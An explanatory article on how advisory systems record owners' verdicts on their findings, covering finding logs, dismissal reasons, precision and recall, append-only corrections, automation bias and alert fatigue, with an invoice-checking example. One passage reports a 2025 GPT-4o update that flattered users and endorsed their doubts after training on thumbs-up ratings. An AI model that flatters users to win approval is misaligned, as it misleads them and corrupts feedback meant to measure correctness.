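# Owner confirmation and correction loops for machine-generated findings

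## What an owner confirmation loop is

An owner confirmation loop is an arrangement between an advisory computer system and the person responsible for whatever the system examines. The system reports suspected problems, and the person checks each report and answers that it is right, partly right or wrong. A lasting record holds the reports and answers, and whoever maintains the system uses it to change how the system behaves. In the basic form of the loop, the system does not act on its findings by, for example, stopping a payment, rewriting code or altering a prescription.

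Such loops already run in several fields. In code review, Anthropic's *Code Review* attaches comments about suspected bugs to a proposed code change, each with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for the developer. In security scanning, GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* describes how developers either fix the code behind an alert or dismiss the alert with a recorded reason. In radiology, Microsoft's *Review the AI Validation dashboard in mPower* describes a dashboard where hospital staff confirm the quality problems that software detects in report text or mark them as false positives. The staff's decision takes priority over the software's. In prescribing, hospital software warns a doctor of a possible drug interaction, and the doctor can heed or override the warning.

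### Finding, owner and verdict

A *finding* is one claim that an advisory system puts to a person, such as "the firm paid this invoice twice". Auditors have long used the word in much the same way. For example, *Audit of Fiscal Service Sensitive Payment Systems* (2026), from the US Treasury's Office of Inspector General, includes a numbered finding that the department's payments bureau issued improper duplicate international payments. The claim has to be definite enough to be true or false. Nobody can confirm "Look into your supplier accounts", because it is advice. A comment that makes two claims, such as that the firm paid an invoice twice and that the supplier's bank details look suspicious, needs to be split into two findings, because one answer cannot cover both.

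The *owner* is the person who is responsible for the matter a finding concerns and gives the verdict on it. For a bug, this is usually the developer who wrote the change; for a drug interaction, it is the prescriber. Owners are worth asking because they have information the system lacks. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical exchange, in which a developer tells CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, that the project already contains the change it proposed. Owners also have a stake in the verdict, since a confirmed finding may show that they made a mistake.

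The *verdict* is the owner's recorded answer to a finding: confirm, correct or dismiss. A correction fits a finding that is partly right, for instance when the firm did pay twice but the system matched the wrong pair of invoices. In its design guidance for AI products, Microsoft recommends telling users that their corrections will also serve as feedback to the system, and warns that repeatedly correcting a system can be more work than doing the task themselves.

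Security vendors already use this vocabulary. In Google Cloud's *Enum Verdict (0.3.0)*, a verdict is a category for "the validity of a finding", with values for true and false positives. In AWS's *verificationState*, every finding is "unknown" by default until someone changes it. A finding without a verdict is unanswered and counts as neither confirmed nor dismissed.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users' reactions, counts a reaction only if it is a clear verdict on the result. This excludes thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence. By this standard, an accountant who replies "thanks, good to know" to a finding has not confirmed it.

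### One full cycle

Later sections reuse the following invented example. In one quarter, a system reads 10,000 supplier invoices and flags 1,000 as possible double payments. Each flagged invoice is one finding, and the head of accounts is the owner.

For example, the system might report that the firm paid a supplier 4,180 euros on 3 March and the same sum on 17 March, under invoice numbers that differ by one digit. It shows both entries but does not move any money. The US Treasury's Do Not Pay service is also advisory. It flags payments that may be improper, but agencies can still make them, which the Cato Institute (2026) considers a gap in the law.

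The head of accounts then checks the bank statement and the delivery notes. If there was one delivery, she confirms the finding. If two deliveries happened to cost the same, she dismisses the finding and says why. If there was a double payment but it involved a third invoice, she corrects the finding.

The finding log keeps the system's original claim next to the owner's answer, because either may turn out to be wrong. GitHub's scanner, for example, moves a dismissed alert to a list of closed alerts with the reason for dismissal and any comment, and a developer who changes their mind can reopen it.

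In the last step, a person or an automated process changes the system. An analyst might read the quarter's dismissals, notice that many concern rent and other fixed monthly charges, and rewrite the matching rule. Some products do part of this automatically. GitHub stops raising an alert for the same code once a developer has dismissed it. CodeAnt AI, another code reviewer, turns a developer's objection into a written instruction that stops similar comments, and the team can edit or delete that instruction later. OpenAI's Codex Security scanner uses changes to a finding's severity to refine its threat model. Anthropic instead collects the reaction counts after the code change merges and uses them to tune its reviewer, but the reactions change nothing in the developer's project.

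Without that last step, the process produces a record but is not a loop. At a European radiology congress in March 2026, Sergey Morozov described a pilot that would let radiologists reject an AI result from inside their imaging software, and he added that "there should be somebody who will check what's actually rejected" (Carey, 2026, in *ECR*). Another speaker, the radiologist Hugh Harvey, said that some vendors offer no direct route for feedback, and that a busy radiologist will not search the documentation for an email address to report one case.

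### Approval gates, chat ratings and labelled data

Three other arrangements also show a person a machine's output and record the response. The person answers different questions from those in an owner confirmation loop, so the records are poor substitutes for a finding log.

| Arrangement | Question to the person | What the record holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner confirmation loop | Is this claim true? | The claim, the owner's answer, later revisions of either | Problems the system never reported |
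| Approval gate | May this action go ahead? | A permission or a refusal | Whether the reason for the action was true |
| Chat rating | Was this reply any good? | Pleasure or displeasure with a whole reply | Which claim in the reply was right or wrong |
| Labelling before deployment | Does this example pass? | A label, sometimes with the type of failure and a reason | What the system gets wrong once it is in use |

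An approval gate holds up an action until someone allows it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent that wants to cancel a customer's order. The software pauses the run and records an interruption instead of cancelling. A person or an automatic policy then approves or rejects the request, and the same run resumes. This produces a decision about the cancellation, but it may reveal little about the facts. For example, a manager could reject a request to reclaim a payment that the firm did make twice, because the supplier has promised to credit the next bill.

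Another difference is that an unanswered approval request stops the action, while an unanswered finding doesn't stop anything. For security work, OpenAI advises developers to keep the action stopped if the review times out.

The two often appear on the same screen. On GitHub, the merge button, which brings a code change into the project, has required another developer's approval from the start, according to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* (2025). Anthropic's findings appear on the same page but neither approve nor block the change, so a developer can merge with every finding still unanswered. Anthropic also shows customers how to turn the findings into a gate by automatically reading the number of serious ones and blocking the merge themselves.

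A thumbs-up on a chat reply is a weaker verdict than it seems. It applies to the whole reply, which may contain a dozen claims, and people also read it as a vote on helpfulness. In interface tests reported in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs for an unhelpful answer, but some who had a potentially harmful answer or a technical fault to report looked for another way to do it. Ratings are also rare. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat assistant for software developers, users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

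Liking an answer is also different from finding it correct. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. The company had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in training. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem, though it blamed a combination of several changes.

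Moving the button from the whole reply to a single finding helps only if the button has one meaning. Anthropic asks developers to click thumbs-down when a finding is "wrong or noisy", which are separate complaints. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in a public tool that reviews research papers. Its users could mark a comment as resolved to show they had dealt with it. They did so for 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down, which suggests that some people clicked "resolve" to dismiss comments they disagreed with.

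Labelling before deployment produces the most careful record of the three. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which language models judge short texts that explain recommendations to customers. Before launch, the team built a test set from expert-written examples, synthetic borderline cases and a sample of real output. Each expert-written example had a pass or fail label from a human rater, the known type of failure and a rationale. Such a set can include failures that the model would have missed, which a finding log cannot. But the team can't estimate everyday error rates from deliberately chosen hard cases, and the set becomes outdated as the product changes. To keep it current, the team added about 300 newly rated texts a week during its live tests. The raters still judge texts against a guideline, whereas the head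 of accounts can check a finding by calling the supplier.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a system reports problems. *Precision* is the share of reported findings that are true. If a system reports 20 findings and 15 are true, its precision is 75%. *Recall* is the share of real problems that the system reported. If those 15 true findings cover 15 of 25 real problems, its recall is 60%.

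Precision is the share of findings that are true, and the log has a row for every finding, true or false. If the owner answers every one correctly, the share she confirms equals the precision. In real logs, some findings go unanswered and some answers are wrong.

Owners may dismiss findings that are true. GitHub's examples of reasonable dismissals include an error in code used only for testing and a flaw that would take more effort to fix than the fix is worth. GitHub has since added another dismissal reason, for a vulnerability that remains in the code while something outside it, such as a firewall, reduces the risk (*Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason*, 2026). Lin and colleagues studied CodeRabbit comments about how code functions. Of the comments that drew a reply, developers rejected 56.2%, including 35.8% that they rejected because the comment was invalid. Counting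 every rejection as an error would therefore overstate the number of errors by more than half.

Owners also leave findings unanswered, and the rejection rate can depend heavily on whether those findings are counted. Lin and colleagues started with 332,693 CodeRabbit comments, of which 31,073 had a reply. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments with a reply, which is about 5% of all the comments. Neither figure is the error rate, since a developer may fix a bug or ignore a bad comment without replying.

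The same caution applies to the claim in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. VentureBeat's *Anthropic rolls out Code Review for Claude Code* reports a spokesperson's explanation that "marked incorrect" means an engineer closed the comment without fixing the problem. The count therefore excludes bad findings that engineers just scroll past, and at launch Anthropic had not published a comparison with expert reviewers' judgement.

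A diligent team can fix much of this within the log by asking for reasons and following up on missing answers. But the log can't be used to measure recall, because that requires a count of the problems the system missed, and the log records only what the system flagged. In the invoice example, even if the head of accounts answered all 1,000 findings perfectly, the log would contain nothing about the other 9,000 invoices, which might include three double payments or three hundred.

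The software's misses are easier to find in radiology, because a radiologist normally reads the whole scan whatever the software has flagged, so there are two readings to compare. Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023), in *Cross-Check QA*, used such a comparison to catch diagnoses that the radiologist had missed. They looked for urgent CT scans that the radiologist had reported as negative and the software as positive, where nobody had opened the software's result. Looking for scans that the radiologist had reported as positive and the software as negative would turn up the software's misses. Nobody in the accounts department reads all 10,000 invoices a second time, so somebody has to draw a sample from the 9,000 and check it by hand.

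## What to record about each finding

If a log holds only the claim and a yes or no, people can use it to calculate a confirmation rate and little else. They need a separate field for each of the other things they might check later, such as whether the system's probabilities were accurate, which version of the system made a mistake, and what the owner looked at before she answered. The log has to capture most of these fields at the time, because people can rarely reconstruct them afterwards.

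### The fields

The log should store the claim in the exact words the owner saw, under an identifier that never changes. Splunk Enterprise Security, which helps security teams sort through alerts, gives each finding an ID such as ES-79845. Finding titles can contain placeholders, and since version 8.1 the software fills in the actual values before it stores the finding. An invoice log should likewise store "The firm paid this supplier 4,180 euros twice, on 3 and 17 March". If it stored only a template and somebody reworded the template in June, the answer the head of accounts gave in April would appear under a claim she had never read.

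The log should also record the evidence the system used and, separately, the evidence the owner consulted. The difference often explains why they disagree. For example, the system may have read two ledger entries while the owner read two delivery notes. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. For every question, the assistant logs its answer, the passages it retrieved, its calls to other software and a retrieval score. A second program then uses that log to diagnose bad answers. Storing the evidence is necessary because running the software again can give different results. When the team repeated one step of the diagnosis with identical inputs, the language model produced a different set of search queries for each of the 78 test questions, and the final diagnosis changed for 16% of turns.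 The team had requested the least random setting, but the server ignored it.

If the system states a probability, the log should keep the original number from before anyone answered, so that someone can check whether about 80% of the findings marked 0.8 turn out to be true. Until then, the number may mean something else. Jiang and colleagues' pipeline includes an AI judge that can overrule a set of fixed rules, and they found that its stated confidence reflected the amount and type of evidence it had rather than its chance of being right. On 45 held-out turns, the pipeline agreed with experts 67% of the time when the judge could overrule the rules only at a confidence of 0.8 or higher, and 71% of the time when the judge always prevailed. The difference is about two turns, so the test mainly shows that the threshold didn't help. Severity needs its own field. Splunk's risk score, for instance,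 can be 420, and it describes the relative risk to a device or user rather than the chance that a finding is true.

A less common field records what would show the finding to be wrong. For the suspected double payment, the system might write "a separate delivery note for each payment". The owner then knows what to look for, and a later reader can check whether a dismissal met the test. One condition is often too few. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, built small programs with known defects and evaluated ways of deciding whether later changes had fixed them. When the only test was the reviewer's own example, the method wrongly classified 37% of the remaining defects as fixed. With three tests, the figure fell to 11%. Alenezi had designed the partial fixes to pass the reviewer's example, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about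 ordinary code, but the mechanism would be the same.

The version of the system means the model, instructions and rules in force when it produced the finding. *Four iteration rounds on a security scanner I run* (Onyekwere, 2026) shows why it is useful to record this. Onyekwere's scanner rates software packages that developers publish for others to use. One package contained login credentials, and the scanner rated it high-risk on every scan from 25 April to 13 May. On 17 May the rating improved, although the package's maintainer, silent for weeks, had done nothing. Onyekwere had released new rules, one of which wrongly treated comments in a configuration file as documentation headings and gave the credentials less weight. If a log records the rule version with each rating, a reader can suspect the scanner before assuming that the maintainer fixed the package.

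The owner's name shows who has to answer. Splunk leaves findings unassigned by default, but it offers a ready-made search that alerts an analyst to findings nobody has dealt with. Someone other than the owner may answer, and a second person may review the answer, so each entry should name the person who made it. In a sample record from GitHub, a developer asks on 1 July to dismiss an alert, and a colleague refuses on 2 July. The record includes both names, both times and the request's expiry date.

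The log needs to record both when the owner first saw the finding and when she answered. Without the time she first saw it, a finding she never opened looks the same as one she read and ignored. The time of her answer shows which documents she could have seen. For example, if she answered in April, she did not overlook a supplier's statement that arrived in May.

The last items to record are the verdict and the reason for it. A code makes reasons countable, and a sentence of free text shows the maintainer what to change. Jiang and colleagues ask their reviewers for both a corrected diagnosis and a written explanation, because the corrected label only identifies the error, while the explanation can point to the rule, instruction or source behind it. GitHub's code scanner accepts a comment of up to 280 characters with a dismissal, but a comment field doesn't guarantee an explanation. In GitHub's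 sample record, the comment only repeats the developer's reason, "won't fix".

If another AI model suggests a verdict, the log should record the suggestion separately from the owner's answer. Splunk has an AI agent that investigates a finding before an analyst opens it, recommends a classification and lists the evidence it consulted, but leaves every field for the analyst to fill in. Semgrep's code scanner is less consistent. Its AI can move findings produced by ordinary rules to a "provisionally ignored" list, but findings from AI detection stay open until a person changes their status, even when the AI considers them false positives.

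### Five reasons for a dismissal

"Dismissed" on its own covers at least five situations, and each calls for a different response.

| Reason | Example | Was the claim true when the system made it? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrue when made | Two deliveries happened to cost the same | No | Fix the matching rule or the data |
| True but not worth acting on | The firm paid a 3-euro charge twice | Yes | Set a minimum amount |
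| True but already known | A clerk asked for the money back last week | Yes | Let the system read open refund requests |
| No longer applicable | The supplier refunded the money before the owner read the finding | Yes | Check again just before showing it |
| Cannot tell | The delivery notes are missing | Unknown | Find the notes or ask the supplier |

Splitting dismissals by reason changes the numbers. Suppose the head of accounts confirms 60 of 100 findings and dismisses the other 40. She marks 15 of those as untrue, 10 as not worth acting on, 8 as already known, 4 as no longer applicable and 3 as impossible to tell. Her confirmation rate is 60%, but if her answers are right, 82 of the 97 claims she could settle were true, a precision of about 85%. A maintainer who saw only the 60% might rewrite a matching rule that mostly works.

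In code review, Alenezi distinguishes two outcomes that don't count as repairs. A concern is "invalid" if the reviewer was wrong from the start and "obsolete" if a later change in requirements makes it irrelevant.

Commercial products offer only some of the five. The table compares Splunk's classifications, which it calls dispositions, with the reasons available in GitHub's code scanning and secret scanning. Secret scanning looks for passwords and keys left in code, and the reasons listed for it come from Microsoft's *Manage GitHub Security Alerts*.

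| Reason | Splunk | Code scanning | Secret scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrue when made | False positive, because of incorrect logic or inaccurate data | False positive | False positive |
| True but not worth acting on | Benign positive (suspicious but expected) | Won't fix, Used in tests, Mitigated | Used in tests |
| True but already known | None | None | None |
| No longer applicable | None | None | Revoked |
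| Cannot tell | None | None | None |

Some of these matches are approximate. Microsoft uses "Revoked" for a credential that is no longer valid, but a developer may have revoked it long before the alert or because of it. If the alert prompted the revocation, the finding was true and useful, and only the recorded times can distinguish the two cases. Splunk's two kinds of false positive are worth copying because they show whether the maintainer should check the detection rule or the data. An accounts department could use the same split to distinguish a bad matching rule from a mistyped invoice number.

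None of the three lists has a code for "already known" or "cannot tell", so an owner who knew about the problem has to pick something less accurate. Splunk has a value called "Undetermined", but it is the default, so a finding that an analyst investigated for an hour without reaching a conclusion is recorded the same way as one the analyst never opened. Administrators can fix this by adding their own values, and they can require users to choose a value before closing a finding.

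The same label can also mean different things in different products, so anyone comparing false-positive rates between products first has to compare the definitions. ACE's *Disposition* page, which defines the labels in a tool for handling security alerts, includes under "false positive" cases where a deliberately broad rule matched what it was meant to match and the match proved harmless. Splunk might label those "benign positive". GitHub's *Dependabot alerts now automatically dismiss false positives for npm (public beta)* (2023) uses the term even more broadly. Dependabot warns developers about vulnerable packages in their projects, and the new feature automatically dismissed certain vulnerabilities in packages used only during development. GitHub expected this to remove 15% of low-impact alerts for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Many of those vulnerabilities may be real but unimportant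 in that setting, which makes them "not worth acting on" rather than untrue.

Other codes describe the team's situation rather than the finding. Semgrep lets users ignore a finding as a false positive, as an acceptable risk or because they have no time to fix it. Lack of time is not evidence of whether the code is faulty. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) added three reasons for closing a comment from its AI code reviewer: "Addressed", "Won't fix" and "Incorrect". Only "Incorrect" clearly records whether the comment was true, since a developer can address a mistaken comment by rewording the code to prevent further confusion.

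### Effective false positives

Some organisations deliberately record how people respond to a finding rather than whether it is correct. Google runs hundreds of automatic checks on its developers' code and calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it. Just under 5% of the warnings from its main checking platform, Tricorder, are effective false positives.

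Google decides whether a warning is an effective false positive by how the developer responds, so its count can include correct warnings and miss wrong ones. For example, one Google check warns developers who ask whether a table contains a certain value when they probably meant to ask about a key. Sometimes the developer did mean the value, so the warning is wrong, but Google doesn't count it as an effective false positive if the developer switches to a more clearly named command anyway. Google does count a warning that identifies a real fault if the developer doesn't understand it and does nothing.

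Another of Google's checks correctly flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function, but developers reported every week that the check was wrong. They had counted the placeholders, and the number matched the arguments. However, the function accepted only one type of placeholder, and they had used others. The reports stopped once the team rewrote the message to explain this. Recording those reports in a finding log as "untrue when made" would have wrongly attributed the problem to the detection rule instead of the message's wording.

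Google's definition makes sense because developers who find warnings useless will stop reading them, whether the warnings are true or not. The rate therefore helps a team decide whether to keep showing a check. It cannot serve as an error rate, partly because it counts no response as a negative one. A log can support both measures if it has one field for what the owner did and another for whether she judged the claim true. A double payment of 3 euros that she ignores would then count as true but not useful.

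### Corrections that leave the original visible

In an append-only record, people can add entries but cannot edit or delete them. To change a verdict, someone adds a new entry that names the one it replaces. The software finds the current verdict by reading the entries in order and taking the latest valid one.

Jiang and colleagues apply this to their support assistant. Reviewers see each diagnosis with its evidence, and they can accept it, replace it with an explanation or mark the case as unsuitable for evaluation. The review page cannot alter the stored diagnosis. It writes reviewers' decisions to a separate append-only store, so rerunning the diagnosis cannot erase them. An unanswered case stays "uncertain", and the team never counts it as agreement. The program may record "no failure" only with positive evidence that the assistant's answer was sound, and it records "unknown" when the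 evidence supports no diagnosis.

Onyekwere appended corrections to his published advisories instead of overwriting them. In May 2026 he noticed that his scanner had reported dangerous commands in 31 packages, checked five by hand and found that many of the warnings were mistaken. He left the advisories and their incorrect severity ratings as they were, put a correction notice at the top of the page and linked it to a list of changes to the scanner. Two days later he found that the repair had caused the mistake with the login credentials, so he added another entry and kept the earlier correction visible.

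The append-only list also preserved a correction to his own measurements. He first calculated that his new rules removed all the mistaken warnings in the sample. Reviews then found two faults in how the scanner applied the rules, and the figure fell to 75%. This is one operator's account of his own work, but outsiders can check much of it in the published record.

If errors stay on display, someone who follows a link straight to an old advisory may miss the notice and think badly of a harmless package. An internal log can avoid this by showing the current verdict first and putting the history one click away. Onyekwere did something similar, since the separate page for each package showed the new rating once the scanner had run again.

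### One verdict, one version of the facts

A verdict describes the facts at a certain time, but many systems reduce it to a status such as "closed" or "complete", which stays in place when the facts change. The status may also have been wrong from the start. Jiang and colleagues examined 2,211 support request threads at Argonne's computing facility. Of the threads that staff had flagged as complete, 18% were not resolved, while 319 resolved threads had no flag. The team therefore stopped relying on the flag and now classifies each request by its content. Splunk avoids part of the problem by keeping a finding's status, such as "new" or "closed", separate from its disposition.

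Alenezi shows how the facts behind a verdict can change, using the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer comments that it accepts −3. The developer's next change only tidies the layout, but the comment now counts as outdated because its line has changed. A second change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third fixes the problem completely. Then someone edits another function that the fix depends on, and zero is accepted again. Of these four later versions, only the third can accurately be called "resolved".

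To measure the effect, Alenezi generated histories for 441 such concerns and ran a full set of hidden tests on every version, which gave 1,284 assessments. He compared the results with a crude rule that marked a concern as resolved once the commented lines changed, and never reconsidered. The defect was still present in 631 assessments, and the rule marked 460 of those (72.9%) as resolved. Alenezi constructed the small programs for the study and chose the mix of cosmetic changes, partial fixes and relapses, so the figure doesn't estimate how often GitHub or its users close comments wrongly. Outside the study too, a changed line doesn't show whether someone repaired the defect or only changed the layout.

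Another policy ran real tests but stopped as soon as a concern passed, and it detected none of the relapses. Alenezi's own method, REVAL, stores each judgement with the version of the code, the tests it ran and the parts of the code those tests depended on. When one of those parts changes, REVAL runs the tests again. With three tests per concern, it caught 80% of the relapses. It reached the same decisions as a method that repeated the same tests after every change, with 34% fewer test runs. On these tiny programs the bookkeeping still made it more than three times slower, so the approach saves time only where a check takes long to run.

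Checking an invoice by hand is laborious in that sense, and an invoice record can hold the same three items. Under Alenezi's advice to "resolve with a receipt", a dismissal would list the delivery notes and bank entries that support it, with their dates. If the supplier later sends a statement covering the same payments, the software can show the owner the dismissed finding again.

Scope matters as well as time. In GitHub's code scanner, developers can fix an alert in one branch (a parallel version of the project) while it stays open in another. But GitHub applies a dismissal to every branch. If a developer dismisses an alert because a function is used only for testing, and another branch uses that function in the live product, that reason is wrong for the second branch. Semgrep's "Fixed" status has a related weakness. It means that the latest scan no longer detected the problem, usually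 because the code changed, though a change in the scanner could have the same effect.

### The life of one invoice record

The suspected double payment from March can illustrate how the log works. The system flags it in April with a probability of 0.8, the head of accounts dismisses it, and a document that arrives in May shows she was wrong.

| Entry | Date | Added by | Content | Current verdict |
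|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 April | System, version 3.2 | "The firm paid this supplier 4,180 euros twice, on 3 and 17 March." Probability 0.8. Evidence: two ledger entries whose invoice numbers differ by one digit. Wrong if: each payment has its own delivery note. | None |
| 2 | 3 April, 9:10 | Log software | The head of accounts opens the finding. | None |
| 3 | 3 April, 9:25 | Head of accounts | Dismiss, untrue when made. "Second delivery." Evidence: two delivery notes. | Dismissed |
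| 4 | 5 May | Accounts clerk | Supplier's statement for April: one invoice, two payments, 4,180 euros in credit. | Dismissed, due for review |
| 5 | 6 May | Head of accounts | Replaces entry 3. Confirm. "The second delivery replaced damaged goods, free of charge." | Confirmed |

The head of accounts made a reasonable decision on 3 April, because she had found the two delivery notes that, under the system's condition, would disprove the finding. The statement showed that the second delivery had no invoice and that somebody had mistyped the number of the first invoice when paying it again. The condition was too weak, and a maintainer who reads entries 1, 3 and 5 together can replace it with "the supplier's statement lists a separate invoice for each payment".

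If she had overwritten entry 3, the log would show only that she confirmed the finding in May. The firm would have lost an example of a mistaken dismissal, which it needs to estimate how often its owners are wrong. It also could not explain why a report printed on 30 April counted this finding as dismissed. The 0.8 stays unchanged, and a later check of the system's probabilities will count the finding as a claim that proved true.

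Entry 3 may also have had consequences before 6 May. Perhaps an analyst read it in April and set the system to ignore any pair of payments with two delivery notes. Entry 5 corrects the verdict on this invoice but would leave that rule in force, and it could hide the next double payment. Every change to the system should therefore list the entries it relies on, so that when someone replaces entry 3, the analyst can find the rule and withdraw it.

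## Getting a reliable verdict from the owner

The head of accounts can wrongly confirm a false finding because the system reported it, or wrongly dismiss a true one because she has already dismissed so many others. These wrong verdicts look the same as correct ones in the finding log.

When an owner confirms a false finding, the cause is often automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Correcting also takes extra effort on many confirmation screens, where the owner can confirm a finding with one click but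 has to type a correction.

### What reviewers mark with and without findings on screen

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, measured how much people's answers change when they can see a machine's findings. They work at Anoki, whose software turns an online shop's product page into a 15-second video ad with four or five scenes. The videos often show the product incorrectly, for example with a suitcase's wheels in the wrong place. AI models check each ad for problems with the product, scene quality, pronunciation, script and sound. Human reviewers then give each finding a thumbs-up, which copies it into their own answer, or a thumbs-down, and add any problems the models missed.

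Five Anoki reviewers checked 120 ads, containing 562 scenes, with the findings on screen. Most of the ads had three reviewers, and a third had only one. Based on the majority for each ad, they marked the product wrong in 60% of scenes. Two people then reviewed 60 of these ads with the findings hidden. On those 60 ads, reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes when the findings were visible and 26% when they were hidden. One of the two had reviewed the same ads two weeks earlier with the findings visible, and that person's share fell from 57% to 19%. Memory can't easily explain that drop, since remembering the findings should have raised the second figure.

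The findings may have revealed real defects that people overlook. A smeared label is easy to miss in a clip of a few seconds until someone points it out. Fading attention may also have contributed. The reviewer who did both passes marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20 when findings were hidden, and typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The same person's marks on those ads showed no such decline when findings were on screen. But the other reviewer's marks held steady without any findings, so fading attention explains only part of the gap.

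The findings may also have swayed reviewers toward agreeing with them. The script-checking model had flagged seven lines in the 60 ads, and the reviewer who did both passes marked all seven as bad with the findings visible but only one with them hidden. Extra time didn't close the gap on the product question. Reviewers without findings who spent 4.1 minutes or longer on an ad marked the product as wrong in 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority verdict on the same ads with findings visible.

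Blind labels could show which explanation is right, but Anoki has them only for other ads. Before the product-checking model existed, annotators labelled 120 scenes, 29 of them as defective. The model later flagged 56 of the 120, and 26 of those flags were right, a precision of 0.46. In the main round, reviewers accepted 75% of the model's product findings. Agarwaal and colleagues warn that the two figures come from different sets of scenes, so the gap between them may not mean that reviewers accepted many false findings. A model's flags are right more often when more scenes are defective, and the main round probably had more defects, since the model flagged 70% of the scenes in that round and only 47% of the labelled ones.

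Whether reviewers accepted too many flags depends on how many scenes were actually defective. On the labelled scenes, the model flagged 26 of the 29 defective scenes and 30 of the 91 sound ones. If it was equally accurate in the main round, its 70% flag rate implies that about 65% of scenes were defective and about 84% of the flags were right. In that case, reviewers were slightly too strict in accepting 75% of the flags. But if the people who worked without findings were right that only 26% of scenes were defective, no more than about 38% of the flags could be correct, and reviewers accepted about twice as many as they should have. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

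Reviewers did reject most of the pronunciation findings, 153 of 187 (82%). That rate was probably reasonable, because in a separate sample of 70 lines that the pronunciation model had flagged, a listener who hadn't seen its output agreed with only 21% of the flags. Reviewers may find it easier to reject a false finding when they can check it quickly, and replaying one spoken line is quicker than comparing a moving suitcase with several catalogue photos.

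These reviewers also had little personal stake in the answers, whereas an owner might resist a finding more strongly. Either way, a confirmation rate of 75% doesn't establish a precision of 75%. If the firm retrains its system on such verdicts, the system may learn to repeat its own errors.

### Habitual dismissal

Hospitals have studied the opposite mistake for decades in how doctors respond to software warnings about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses. If most warnings are irrelevant, doctors start to dismiss all of them out of habit, including the ones that matter. Researchers call this alert fatigue.

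The older studies found high override rates but disagreed widely on whether the overrides were mistakes. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies from 2000 to 2019. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Clinicians who checked the overrides against guidelines and patient records judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. The ranges also depend on the type of alert:

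| Type of alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that experts judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Risk to older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |

So a hospital that knows only its override rate can't tell whether its doctors are careless or its alerts are poor. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) has the same difficulty. It covers 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Many of these overrides look sensible. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and in 52% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug since staff recorded the allergy, apparently without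 lasting concern.

However, prescribers still overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. If they had weighed each alert, that rate would probably have differed more from the rate for other alerts. The earlier doses are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because some patients may have received them only after another prescriber overrode an alert out of habit. Masud and colleagues raise habitual overriding as an alternative explanation for their results.

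A good overall score can hide poor responses to the alerts that matter. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had three clinicians review 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, all for medications whose alerts doctors often overrode. The reviewers judged only 28 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant and the doctors' responses appropriate in 92.4% of cases. But a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right 92.7% of the time, because 354 of the alerts were irrelevant. Doctors responded appropriately to only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an appropriate response, so these small counts are uncertain.

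Park and colleagues also found that the software's log understated overrides. A doctor would delete an order after an alert, which the log counted as heeding the alert, and then enter the same order again within 48 hours. The log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but at least 155 of those 182 were overrides. The head of accounts could do something similar by confirming a double payment and never asking the supplier for the money back.

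High override rates can be avoided. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts that warn about certain painkillers only when a patient's genes affect how the body processes them. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. Override rates ranged from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology, so the same alert can suit one group of owners much better than another.

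Some dismissals happen because the alert appears at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert for doctors to verify the medicines a new patient takes at home. It can appear before the pharmacists have finished their part of the work, when the doctor can't usefully do this. Before blaming an owner for a run of dismissals, the maintainer should check whether the owner could have acted on the findings.

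### Why a wrong "all clear" is harder to catch

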